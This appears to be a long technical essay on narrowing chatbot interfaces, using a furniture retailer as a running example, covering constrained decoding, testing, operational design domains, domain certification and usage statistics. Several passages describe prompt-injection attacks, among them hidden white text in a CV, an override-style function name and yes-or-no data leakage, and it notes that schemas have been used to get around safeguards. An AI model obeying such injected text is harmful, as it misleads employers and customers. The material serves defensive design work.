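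Microsoft now offers FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the announcement, Microsoft says that most agents in use rely on a defensive system prompt or a "hand-rolled allowlist", neither of which is deterministic. That seems wrong for an allowlist of exact values, which always returns the same result for the same input. Such a list fails when the developer leaves another field unrestricted.

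### What still gets through?

An attacker can still make the reading model report a false value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that screens job applications, where an applicant can hide instructions in white text on a white page. A separate model reads each CV and returns fields such as years of experience, so the hidden text can't make the agent reject the other applicants, but it can make the model report 20 years of experience for someone who has two. That number passes every check, and an employer may trust a neat table more than the CV.

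Jacob and colleagues treat this kind of deception as separate from prompt injection and leave it out of their threat model. Their zeros therefore mean that no attacker gave the agent a new task, but an attacker could still have misled it about its existing task. Where a mistake would be serious, the program needs to get the value from another source, such as the order database, or have a person check the original text.

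Open text fields let through much more. If a "notes" field contains a complete injection, constrained decoding ensures only that the field is a correctly quoted string. For a programming assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict description of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They say an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion, but a name such as `ignore_your_rules` would fit within the limit.

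Even closed fields carry some information. A field with N possible values can carry at most

log₂ N bits per reply.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A field with 8 possible values, such as the retailer's list of reasons, carries 3 bits. A record with all four of the retailer's fields has 48,000 possible values and carries just under 16 bits, about as much as two typed characters.

However, the information in replies adds up. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so seven replies from an 8-value field would be enough to reveal it. A reading model should have no access to secrets, and the program should limit how often anyone can query it. With enough requests, even a field with two permitted values can convey forbidden text, as in the yes-or-no attack that Glukhov and colleagues describe. That attack depends on users writing their own instructions, so an application that restricts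 the output should restrict the input too.

The number of bits in an output is also a poor measure of the damage it can do. Costa and colleagues reasonably consider a single true or false unlikely to carry an injection, but if the field is called "approve refund" and the wardrobe cost £640, one wrong value can lose the retailer £640.

An observer may also be able to guess what was in an email without reading any field, by seeing which tools the agent calls or how long it takes. FIDES controls where data goes, but Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would block too many useful actions.

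People have also used output schemas to get around models' own safeguards, so an application should never accept a schema from its users.

### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether a fixed schema makes models reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON record than when they could reason freely. The tasks included school mathematics problems and joining the last letters of several names. The company dottxt, which develops software for structured output, published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that the comparison was unfair because the two conditions differed in more than the constraint.

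A schema that permits only the final answer is likely to do some harm, because the model has nowhere to write down intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning reduces what a model can compute. Developers can avoid this by putting a "reason" field before the answer, or by letting the model reason freely and applying the schema only at the end.

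Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of blocking tokens. They start with a proof. Suppose the correct answer has T tokens, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step. If the schema permits the correct answer, its probability under constrained decoding is

P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely. It becomes more likely whenever the software blocks a token that the model might have chosen by mistake along the way.

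The proof requires the schema to permit the correct answer, which it didn't for the out-of-stock lamp. It also requires the prompt and the reasoning to be the same with and without the schema, so the result doesn't cover a schema that changes how the model reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results on the task of joining the last letters of four names. In the first column, the model had to reason inside a JSON record. In the other two, it reasoned freely, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote the answer as JSON, either without constrained decoding or with it.

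| Model (% correct) | Reasoning inside JSON, constrained | Free reasoning, then unconstrained JSON | Free reasoning, then constrained JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

When the reasoning was held fixed, constrained decoding raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points for all six models. Reasoning inside JSON was worse than free reasoning for five of them, sometimes by about 20 points. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. When Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B reasoned inside JSON, their results had standard deviations of 28 and 27 points across three descriptions of the task.

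In these tests the schema also required exactly four letters. Such rules about the answer itself helped more consistently than rules about brackets and quotation marks, with gains of up to 17.4%. The retailer could use the same idea by allowing only products the customer has bought.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the prompt and the required format, not constrained decoding, cause most of the reported losses. In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick also mainly blame the prompt. Reddy, Walker and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, describing the schema in the prompt without enforcing it lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. They call this loss marginal and attribute the main loss to constrained decoding. The prompt can hardly explain the main loss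 where it lowered scores by only 0.2 points, but most developers wouldn't consider a 5.2-point loss marginal.

The two views may be compatible. Blocking tokens could do harm while a model is working out its answer but not when it only has to write the answer down. A small test of self-correction in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) fits this explanation. A model's accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when it had to follow a schema while reviewing its own work. With the schema, 23 correct answers became wrong and 11 wrong answers became correct. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

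Both sides recommend similar designs in practice. Reddy and colleagues have the model write a free draft, then apply the schema to a second version. Another model rated short summaries written this way above directly constrained ones about 80% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues favour letting a single model reason freely and then switch to the schema for the answer. In their tests, the switch added fewer than 15 tokens, while a separate formatting step nearly doubled the token count.

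Constrained decoding also takes some computing time at every step. Nguyen and colleagues, citing Geng and colleagues' work on JSONSchemaBench (2025), note that this time increases with the complexity of the schema. Their own tests used simple records, puzzles and mathematics, so they don't show how well models handle long forms that also require a lot of reasoning.

For the furniture retailer, matching "a big crack in the top" to "arrived damaged" takes little reasoning, so a schema should barely affect the model's accuracy there. Deciding whether a made-to-order wardrobe qualifies for a refund ten weeks after delivery may take several steps, and the model should be free to write them out before filling in the schema. But the model writes those steps as free-form text while reading the customer's message, so the program has to delete them before another model sees the record.

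## Does a narrow interface give a domain specification that can be checked?

The retailer's form uses closed lists that a program can check, so in one sense it gives the retailer a domain specification. The lists guarantee membership, meaning that a program can decide whether any given input belongs to the domain. They don't guarantee complete testing, meaning that someone has tried every input in the domain, or acceptable results, meaning that every input in the domain leads to a result that is acceptable for the person who receives it. A company that says it has specified and tested its chatbot could mean any of the three.

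Developers can test every possible submission if the lists are short enough, as they are for the form, which allows 48,000. But the lists don't include what the model writes in reply or who reads it, and whether the results are acceptable depends on both.

With an open field, the developer has to choose between two definitions of the domain. If the domain includes any note of up to 200 characters, a program can check membership exactly, but the bolognese recipe passes. If it includes only notes about a return, the program has to judge what each note means.

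With fixed intents behind a text box, the developer knows exactly which records the model may produce. Staff can test the code that handles those records without running a model, but they can't test every message that customers might type or show that each one leads to the right record. A valid record can still be the wrong one, as it was for the customer who wanted to cancel a fitting and lost her wardrobe order.

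| Interface | Exact membership check | Complete testing | Acceptable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed fields only | Yes | Possible if there are few combinations | Need a separate review |
| Closed fields and a note | Only for the note's length and characters | No | Not established |
| Text box with fixed intents | For records, but not for what customers meant | Possible for records, not for messages | Also depend on how the model interprets the message |
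| Text box with a scope classifier | No, only a judgement | No | Not established |

### How do other engineers specify a domain?

Engineers who build self-driving cars use the term operational design domain, or ODD, for the conditions in which a system should work. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) quotes the definition in SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation. The standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on places, times of day, traffic and types of road.

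A second standard, ISO 34503, requires an ODD definition to use a hierarchical taxonomy of static and dynamic conditions, and sets requirements for the definition's format (ISO, 2023). A manufacturer might, for example, limit a system to dry motorways in daylight at speeds below 80 km/h. If it starts to rain, the car is outside its ODD even though nothing about the car has changed.

The retailer's form resembles such a definition because it also sets permitted values for several conditions. But the form describes a message, while an ODD describes the world around the system. A car has sensors to measure the rain, whereas the retailer has only the customer's word that the table arrived damaged.

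An ODD is also much harder to test completely than the form. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so the tests have to cover the essential scenarios. Two drives on the same dry motorway can differ in thousands of ways that the ODD doesn't mention. The form doesn't have this variation if the program builds the prompt only from the four checked values.

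Specialists disagree about what an operational design domain (ODD) should contain. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the term can refer to the conditions that engineers ideally expect or only to those they can actually specify. The paper also says that engineers often use machine learning because they can't write a full specification, so they give the system examples to learn from. This applies to chatbots too, since a retailer that could list every request and the right answer to each would have less reason to use a language model.

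Experts usually write an ODD by hand, early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives one from data, in a form that is bounded, deterministic and open to inspection. The retailer could similarly build its menus from past customer messages, but the menus would then omit anything customers had never mentioned, including problems with new products.

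### Has anyone written one for a language model?

Several researchers have proposed extending the idea beyond vehicles. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that without an ODD, the risks of general-purpose models are intractable to evaluate because the models have too many possible uses. She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every kind of journey.

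Khlaaf's proposed ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk. Anyone deploying a general model has to assess each intended use separately. For the furniture chatbot, the assessment would cover delivery staff and people who share a customer's home, as well as the customer.

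This gives an assessor a good list of considerations, but it can't serve as a membership check. For example, a program would still have to judge whether a question about a mattress and back pain belongs under "human health", one of the application subcategories.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from 2025 that defines the ODD for AI systems in rail. The paper argues that all uses of AI would benefit from one. Its simple example is a model that detects welding defects in images, a far narrower task than answering customers.

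*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a more direct approach for language-model agents. It treats the operational design domain (ODD) as a certified subset of all possible situations. Before the agent carries out a plan, one software layer checks whether the current situation is inside that subset and, if it isn't, cuts the plan down to the permitted part. Every guarantee that depends on the ODD becomes invalid when the situation falls outside it.

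The paper's example is a robot that could physically drive down a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy forbids this at certain hours. A clock and a map are enough to check whether the robot is allowed there. A chatbot's software could similarly check whether the customer has logged in, whether the order exists and whether the shop still sells the product, but it couldn't check in this way whether a sentence is about furniture.

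The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a related document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which sets out the conditions under which an organisation authorises an agent to act. Such a profile can limit the agent's actions precisely. But none of these proposals gives an exact test of what a free-text request means, so the form's lists are still easier to check, though they specify a much smaller domain.

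### Can staff review every answer?

If an interface allows few enough inputs, a company can examine what the model does with each one, as well as check whether an input is allowed. Glukhov and colleagues make this argument for their prompt templates. A developer could group past conversations by similarity, turn each group into a template, and have people vet every template. The approach also works for a form, since the program turns each submission into a fixed prompt.

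They then argue that if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the developer can run every prompt in advance, save the answers and replace the model with a lookup table. When a customer submits the form, the program finds the matching row and displays its text. Nobody can exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions, because no model is running.

The steps for the retailer would be:

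1. Generate a reply for each of the 48,000 submissions.
2. Have staff read every reply and correct or replace the bad ones.
3. Save the approved replies under their four codes.
4. Switch off the model and serve the saved replies.

If each reply takes two minutes to read, the review takes 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. Reviewing two thirds of the replies would also require someone who reads French or Spanish. The table would be easy to store, since at about 1,000 characters per reply it would take up roughly 48 megabytes.

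The retailer could save most of that time if the reply depends on the type of furniture rather than the individual product. Suppose the 400 products fall into 12 groups, with the same rules for every product in a group, and ordinary code inserts the product's name. That leaves 5 × 12 × 8 × 3 = 1,440 replies to review, which takes 48 hours. But someone has to check that the products in each group follow the same rules. A made-to-order wardrobe in the ordinary wardrobe group would get the wrong returns policy every time.

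Glukhov and colleagues say that vetting works regardless of what the variables in a template contain. This is true only if no model can read those contents as instructions. They also acknowledge that checking all combinations of inputs and outputs could require unreasonable resources, and that a lookup table would be far less useful than a live model.

Reviewers can miss bad replies even if they check every reply. If 1% of the replies are bad, reviewers who catch 95% of those 480 will approve the other 24. The lookup table makes these errors easier to fix, since staff can correct one row without changing any other.

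The retailer therefore gets its strongest guarantee from the version that needs no chatbot at run time. A live model is most useful for questions that nobody anticipated, such as whether the sofa will fit up a narrow staircase, but nobody can have approved those answers in advance.

The model is still useful, because writing 48,000 replies from scratch at ten minutes each would take 8,000 hours, five times as long as reviewing its drafts. It would write those drafts before the service opens, so staff could discard bad ones before any customer saw them.

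### What can a smaller number of tests show?

A retailer that keeps the live model may want to test only some of the submissions. Software testers often aim to include every pair of values at least once, because a fault may appear only when two particular values occur together. For example, the program might handle repairs and Spanish separately but have no text for repairs in Spanish.

For the retailer's form, this takes 3,200 tests. There are 400 × 8 = 3,200 pairs of product and reason, and each test can include only one pair, so a smaller set can't cover them all. The tester can cover the other two fields without adding tests by rotating their values. Each product appears in eight tests, which leaves room for all five request types and all three languages. Across all the tests, every request type also appears with every reason and every language, and every reason appears with every language.

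The 3,200 tests cover one submission in 15 and can miss a fault that depends on three values. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer only when a customer wants to exchange a mattress after a change of mind. Only one test combines a mattress with a change of mind, and it has a one-in-five chance of being about an exchange. To include every combination of three values, the retailer would need 400 × 8 × 5 = 16,000 tests.

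Testing pairs of values works best for ordinary code, where a programmer has written separate instructions for particular values and most instructions depend on only a few of them. A language model processes the whole prompt at once, so passing the tests for every pair is some evidence about the model, but it gives testers less reason than with ordinary code to assume that untested combinations will behave the same way.

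Random testing supports a claim about the overall failure rate. Suppose the retailer draws 3,000 submissions at random, with every submission equally likely, and finds no bad reply. If a proportion p of all submissions gave bad replies, the probability of such a clean run would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Testers sometimes approximate this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of tests run without a failure.

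A rate of 0.1% could still mean 48 faulty submissions. If only one submission is faulty, 3,000 random tests have a 6% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the retailer would have to test 45,600 different submissions, which is nearly all of them.

Customers don't use the form at random either. If most of them are returning the same ten products, an even sample of possible submissions is a poor guide to the failures they will encounter. The retailer can correct for this by drawing its tests from real submissions, but that would not give it a bound for hostile users, who can pick whatever submission they like.

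A hostile user doesn't need inside knowledge to find the faulty submission. At one request per second, a script could submit all 48,000 combinations in 13 hours and 20 minutes, save the replies and search them for a refund the retailer never meant to offer. Rate limits would slow this down. The retailer can also use the same script to test every combination before the form goes live, which would be impossible with a text box.

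### How long does a review stay valid?

All these counts assume that the same submission always produces the same reply. A live model normally chooses tokens at random, so a submission can produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next. If a submission produces a bad reply 1% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

To be 95% confident that a single submission fails less than 1% of the time, the retailer needs to run it 299 times without a failure. Doing this for all 48,000 submissions would produce more than 14 million replies, too many for anyone to read. A program could judge them, but it would make mistakes of its own. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes calculating bounds on rare harmful outputs with the help of a safety oracle, a separate check that determines whether an answer is harmful. Any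 such bound depends on the oracle being right.

A developer can set a model to pick the most probable token each time. This removes most of the variation, but a hosted model may still give different answers to the same prompt because tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks highest. Saving the approved replies is more dependable.

Updates cause a similar problem. When a provider replaces a model, the retailer's review and its 3,000 clean tests apply only to the old model's replies. They are not evidence about the new model, even if it scores better on every public benchmark. The retailer can ask for a fixed version, but providers eventually retire old versions.

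The retailer can keep its saved replies when it changes models, but they go out of date when the facts change. If the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, all 9,600 saved replies about returns (400 × 8 × 3) may be wrong. If it changes the assembly instructions for one table, up to 120 replies (5 × 8 × 3) need review. Unless the retailer records which documents each reply depends on, it will have to review every reply after every change.

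Some facts change too quickly for this. If the program adds "in stock" or "out of stock" to each prompt, the number of possible prompts doubles from 48,000 to 96,000. Adding exact delivery dates would increase it much further. For dates, the retailer can instead save a reply with a blank and let ordinary code fill it in.

### What if the form never asked?

A reviewer can read all 48,000 replies and still approve one that is dangerous for some customers. Suppose a customer chooses "replacement part", a chest of drawers, "part missing" and "English". The saved reply apologises and promises the part within ten days. The reviewer pictures a missing drawer handle and approves the reply, but it also goes to customers missing a part that makes the chest unsafe to use.

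The missing part is the strap that fixes the chest to the wall, and the customer has a two-year-old who likes to climb. The customer should move the chest out of the child's reach today. Every submitted value is on the list allowed for its field, the reply follows company policy, and the strap arrives on time. The form had no field for which part was missing or who lived in the house.

Write s for a customer's full situation, f(s) for the submission that the form records, and r(x) for the reply to a submission x. Many different situations produce the same submission. A reply is acceptable only if

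r(x) is acceptable in every situation s for which f(s) = x.

The server can check the submission x, but it never receives the situation s. A reviewer therefore has to imagine every situation in which each submission might be sent, and the number of submissions tested doesn't show how well the reviewer has done this. The reviewer is judging the specification's adequacy, meaning whether it captures the situations in which the service is acceptable to use.

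The retailer could add a field for the missing part, or put a warning in every reply about a chest of drawers. The warning takes less work and also protects customers who would have chosen the wrong part. Asking whether a small child lives in the house would double the number of possible submissions to 96,000, and some customers wouldn't think of a visiting grandchild.

Amer and colleagues make the same distinction for policies on what a model may say, noting that perfect compliance with a policy doesn't show that it was the right policy. They add that a restriction can itself cause harm by blocking a warning or a remedy. With a text box, the customer might have mentioned the strap and the model might have replied with a warning, but the form prevented both.

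They also point out that a restriction can hide the evidence against it. If customers can't report which part is missing, the retailer will never learn from its records that straps keep going missing. Few complaints through a closed form would therefore be weak evidence that the form is adequate, and a company that uses one needs another way for people to report what it leaves out, such as a phone number that staff answer.

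Developers can find some of these gaps by asking people who know the work. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems for school assessment, healthcare and predicting financial distress. It separates explicit constraints, such as regulations, from implicit ones that exist only in professional practice. For instance, a teacher may have unwritten expectations about what shows that a pupil has understood an idea.

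Xu and colleagues describe a case in which auditors at an Audit Office worked with a model that applied the office's existing written criteria. The exchange exposed inconsistencies in the criteria, and the office refined them. Xu and colleagues recommend adding each confirmed correction to the rules and running the same case again. Their method improves the information the model receives and doesn't limit what users may type, but the same review cycle would work equally well for a form. It also suggests that the first version of a domain specification won't be adequate.

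Medical regulators assess adequacy against a device's intended use, meaning its purpose and the patients it is for. In November 2024 the Digital Health Advisory Committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed medical devices built on generative AI. In its background paper for the meeting, the FDA noted that a model able to take on new tasks can make the limits of a device's intended use uncertain. A maker can label a device "for adults with mild insomnia", but someone with chest pain can still type into the text box.

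In November 2025 the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and then variations such as selling it without a prescription or offering it to children. The same software could be sold with or without a prescription, but without one, no doctor has examined the patient and decided that the chatbot is suitable. The service then has to find out who is using it, and a form with questions only about mood and sleep could accept someone in immediate danger. The discussions were advisory and didn't set rules for makers.

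### Can a developer bound the output instead?

Another approach lets customers type anything but puts a mathematical limit on what the model returns. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, call it domain certification. The limit holds for every possible prompt, including prompts designed to defeat it.

The method, called VALID, uses two models. A capable general model L writes a reply y to the user's prompt x. A much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the domain, then calculates the probability of y without x as input. A guide trained on furniture conversations should assign a fairly high probability to text about furniture and an extremely low one to a bolognese recipe.

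The program accepts the reply only if

log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N,

where L(y|x) is the probability that the general model gives the reply, G(y) is the guide's probability for it, N is the length of the reply in tokens, and k is a threshold that the developer sets. If the reply fails, L writes another, up to T attempts in total. After that the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows from the rule. If the program accepts y, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so one attempt can't return y with a higher probability than that. With T attempts, the probability is at most T times as large:

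probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

Nothing on the right depends on the prompt, so no wording can push the probability above this limit.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and a reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 0.01, the limit on the reply's probability is (2⁵ × 0.01)²⁰ = 0.32²⁰, or about 1 in 8 billion. If the guide gives each token of a furniture reply a probability of 0.05, the limit is 1.6²⁰, which is far above 1 and so doesn't restrict that reply.

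Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guide models had between 34 and 184 million parameters, which is small by current standards. For the medical system, L was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the off-topic texts came from a general collection of questions and answers.

The threshold k was first set so that the system rejected 10% of the on-topic texts. For 95% of the off-topic texts in all three domains, the probability that the system would produce that exact text was then provably below 1 in 10 billion. With a looser threshold, the medical system rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only about 1% of on-topic ones.

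Stricter guarantees lead to more refusals. To keep the limit at 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic text in the medical test set, the system had to reject 15% of the on-topic texts. Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. They counted an item only if the general model answered it correctly and VALID would have accepted the correct long answer.

| Limit on each off-topic text | PubMedQA score |
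|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

These figures are for a single attempt. With more attempts, the system can answer more on-topic questions, and the limit rises only in proportion to T.

The guarantee applies to only one exact text at a time. A customer who wants a bolognese recipe would accept any of a huge number of wordings, so to bound the chance of getting some recipe, the developer would have to add up the limits for all of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is intractable, so they use the worst case in a finite set of off-topic texts.

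This matters for their example of a company that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. They suggest a limit of about 1 in a billion, which is low enough for any single off-topic text. But if the company's test set had 10,000 such texts, each just within the limit, the combined limit would be 1 in 100,000 per request, or more than 3,000 off-topic replies a year. The real number could be far lower, but the certificate wouldn't prove it.

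The test texts were also very different from their domains. Film reviews, for example, read very little like Shakespeare, though the researchers included an old Bible to make that test harder. A guide trained on furniture conversations might assign a high probability to advice on repairing a competitor's sofa.

The guide can't check whether a reply fits the question because its input doesn't include the prompt. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the question's subject in its answer. They also consider an attack in which the user makes the model repeat a string to which the guide assigns unusually high probability. The limit would still hold for the resulting text, but it could be too loose to help.

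VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject, but Emde and colleagues don't claim it makes the answers correct. The guide probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. "You can claim the refund after your flight" and "You can't claim the refund after your flight" would both look like normal airline text, so the method offers little protection against the mistake that led to the Air Canada tribunal case.

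Domain certification makes most sense for the retailer if it keeps a text box. Customers could then ask about the narrow staircase, and any particular off-topic reply would be very unlikely, though the system would sometimes refuse to answer. If customers can only use the four menus, staff can read the 48,000 replies themselves, and they would also catch the false promises that the guide model would let through.

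## How much of what people want can a fixed set of options cover?

If the furniture retailer replaces its chatbot with four menus, staff can read every reply in advance, but a customer with a narrow staircase can't ask about it. The number of customers who lose out depends on how varied their requests are. A short list can serve nearly everyone if most people want the same few things.

### Adding up the frequencies

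Suppose the retailer sorts everything its customers ask for into kinds of request, and let pᵢ be the share of requests that are of kind i. If the form's options can express the kinds in a set S, its coverage is

coverage(S) = Σ pᵢ, summed over every kind i in S.

If returns make up 20% of requests, delivery dates 15% and opening hours 12%, a menu with only those three options covers 47%. A menu of k options covers the most requests when it lists the k most frequent kinds.

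To see how coverage grows with the list, assume there are 10,000 kinds of request, each with a frequency proportional to 1/rank. The second most common kind then occurs half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. The commonest k kinds cover

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000).

The denominator is about 9.79. For k = 100 the numerator is about 5.19, so the 100 most common kinds cover 53% of requests. The 1,000 most common cover 76%. Making the list ten times longer adds about 23 percentage points, and covering 90% of requests takes about 3,760 kinds.

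This distribution is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The 100 most common kinds would cover 93% of requests if frequency were proportional to 1/rank^1.5, but only 9% if it were proportional to 1/√rank. A retailer therefore has to look at its own customers' messages to know how many options are enough.

Staff could pick 400 past messages at random and mark the ones the form can express. If they mark 300, coverage is about 75%, give or take 4 points. The messages have to come from a text box, emails or phone calls, not from the form's own records.

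The Good–Turing estimate uses past messages to predict what share of future requests will be of a kind not seen before. This share is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of messages. If 240 kinds appear only once in 2,000 messages, the estimate is about 12%.

Coverage counts every request equally, which can mislead. Few customers ask about a missing wall strap, so leaving it off the menu barely changes the figure, but a child could be hurt without one. The retailer should include some options because leaving them out could cause harm, even if customers rarely choose them.

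### What do people ask general assistants?

The best public data come from the companies that run the assistants. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven topics. Three topics made up about 77% of use: practical guidance (29%), writing (24%) and seeking information (24%).

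These topics are very broad, so they are weak evidence that a menu would work. Practical guidance, for example, includes school tutoring, fitness plans and ideas for fantasy football team names. With finer categories, the largest ones account for a much smaller share.

Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, sorts conversations by the work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In its March report, *Learning curves*, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on its Claude.ai website in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025. Anthropic reported in January that the November data included over 3,000 different tasks. If those tasks had followed the 1/rank pattern, the top ten would have made up about 34%, so actual demand was more spread out than in the illustration.

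The June 2026 edition of the same index sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. The largest were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%) (Anthropic, 2026). El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* lists the ten most common types of request in one country from the June data. Schoolwork came first with 7.7%, followed by promotional writing with 4.5%.

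| Assistant and period | How requests were sorted | Largest groups counted | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | 7 topics | 3 | 77% |
| Claude, spring 2026 | More than 30 types of output | 3 | 43% |
| Claude in Uruguay, June 2026 | Types of request | 10 | 31% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Over 3,000 work tasks | 10 | 24% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Work tasks | 10 | 19% |

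The rows describe different users and periods, so they don't isolate the effect of using finer categories. But anyone who quotes a coverage figure should also say how specific the categories are, because a menu whose only option is "help me with something" would cover every request without giving the system any information about what the user wants.

What people ask for also changes over time. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image tools. Some changes last only a few days. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A menu based on one week's messages could be badly out of date a few weeks later.

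### Why isn't "writing" a menu option?

A button labelled "writing" doesn't include the text the user wants help with. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, translate or summarise something the user had supplied. Based on writing's share of messages in mid-2025, that is roughly 16% of all messages. A developer could offer "translate" with a menu of languages, but the user would still need an open field to paste in the text.

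A user can paste a request for a bolognese recipe into that field and choose "improve this text", but the option is useless without the field. For such requests, the share that the category's name covers doesn't measure how many people a purely closed form could serve.

Other requests fit closed fields quite well. Chatterji and colleagues use the example of two runners to distinguish factual questions from advice. One wants the Boston Marathon qualifying times by age and gender, which a form with two menus could provide. The other wants a training plan that suits their goals and fitness. A form could offer a few goals and fitness levels, but it would have no place to mention a knee that hurts only on downhill runs.

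Many messages make sense only as part of a conversation. In an invented example from the same paper, someone asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers, then types "10 more". A "show more" button would handle that, but not a request that adds a condition, such as "10 more, but nothing educational".

Longer conversations make the problem worse. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. If a menu had an independent 90% chance of being able to express each of a user's 13 instructions, it could express all of them only about 25% of the time. Real instructions aren't independent, and people would probably settle for fewer changes if each one took several clicks. Still, a menu that covers most single messages may cover far fewer whole tasks.

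### A bank with 700 intents

People want a narrower range of things from a service with one purpose, and the company often already has the information it needs to meet their requests. Bank of America launched Erica, a virtual assistant in its mobile app, in 2018. In April 2024, the bank counted 1.7 million requests a month for account or routing numbers, 1.5 million to find transactions, and 900,000 for help with transfers and bills (Bank of America, 2024).

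Those three groups add up to 4.1 million requests a month. Erica had answered 800 million requests since its launch, or very roughly 11 million a month, so the three groups equaled about a third of the monthly average. Their real share was probably lower, because use had grown by 2024. But a customer who wants their account number has nothing to paste in, unlike someone who wants a letter edited.

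Bank of America customers can type requests to Erica in their own words. In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, chief technology officer Hari Gopalkrishnan described the task as understanding short bursts of text and mapping them to "a set of clear intents". If a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch, Erica finds Jorge in the customer's contacts, fills in the amount and the memo, and shows the customer the payment to confirm. The memo can contain any text, but the payment system only has to store it.

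The article reports more than 700 intents, but Bank of America's own statement, *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), refers to a library of more than 700 responses. The statement also reports more than 75,000 updates since the launch, or over 25 a day, so a fixed list of this size takes constant work.

Customers can also fail to find an option that a list includes. Before building Erica, the bank asked people why they phoned to order a chequebook when they could do it in the app. According to Gopalkrishnan, they typically said the feature was hard to find on a small screen, three levels down in the menus. The text box could therefore be useful without adding a service.

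In about 40% of visits, customers start by typing a question, then pick the closest match from a list of common questions. If none fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers to connect them with a person by chat, phone or appointment. A person who takes over in chat receives the transcript, so the customer needn't start again. The other 60% of visits begin on a home page with notifications about spending and subscriptions. The bank had counted 3 billion client interactions by August 2025, but more than 1.7 billion of them involved such notifications, so the total is a poor measure of how many questions Erica has answered.

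Gopalkrishnan told American Banker that a large language model would be "overkill" for customers' questions, and that even a 2% chance of telling a customer something false was too high. Erica can still choose the wrong answer, but only from answers the bank has approved.

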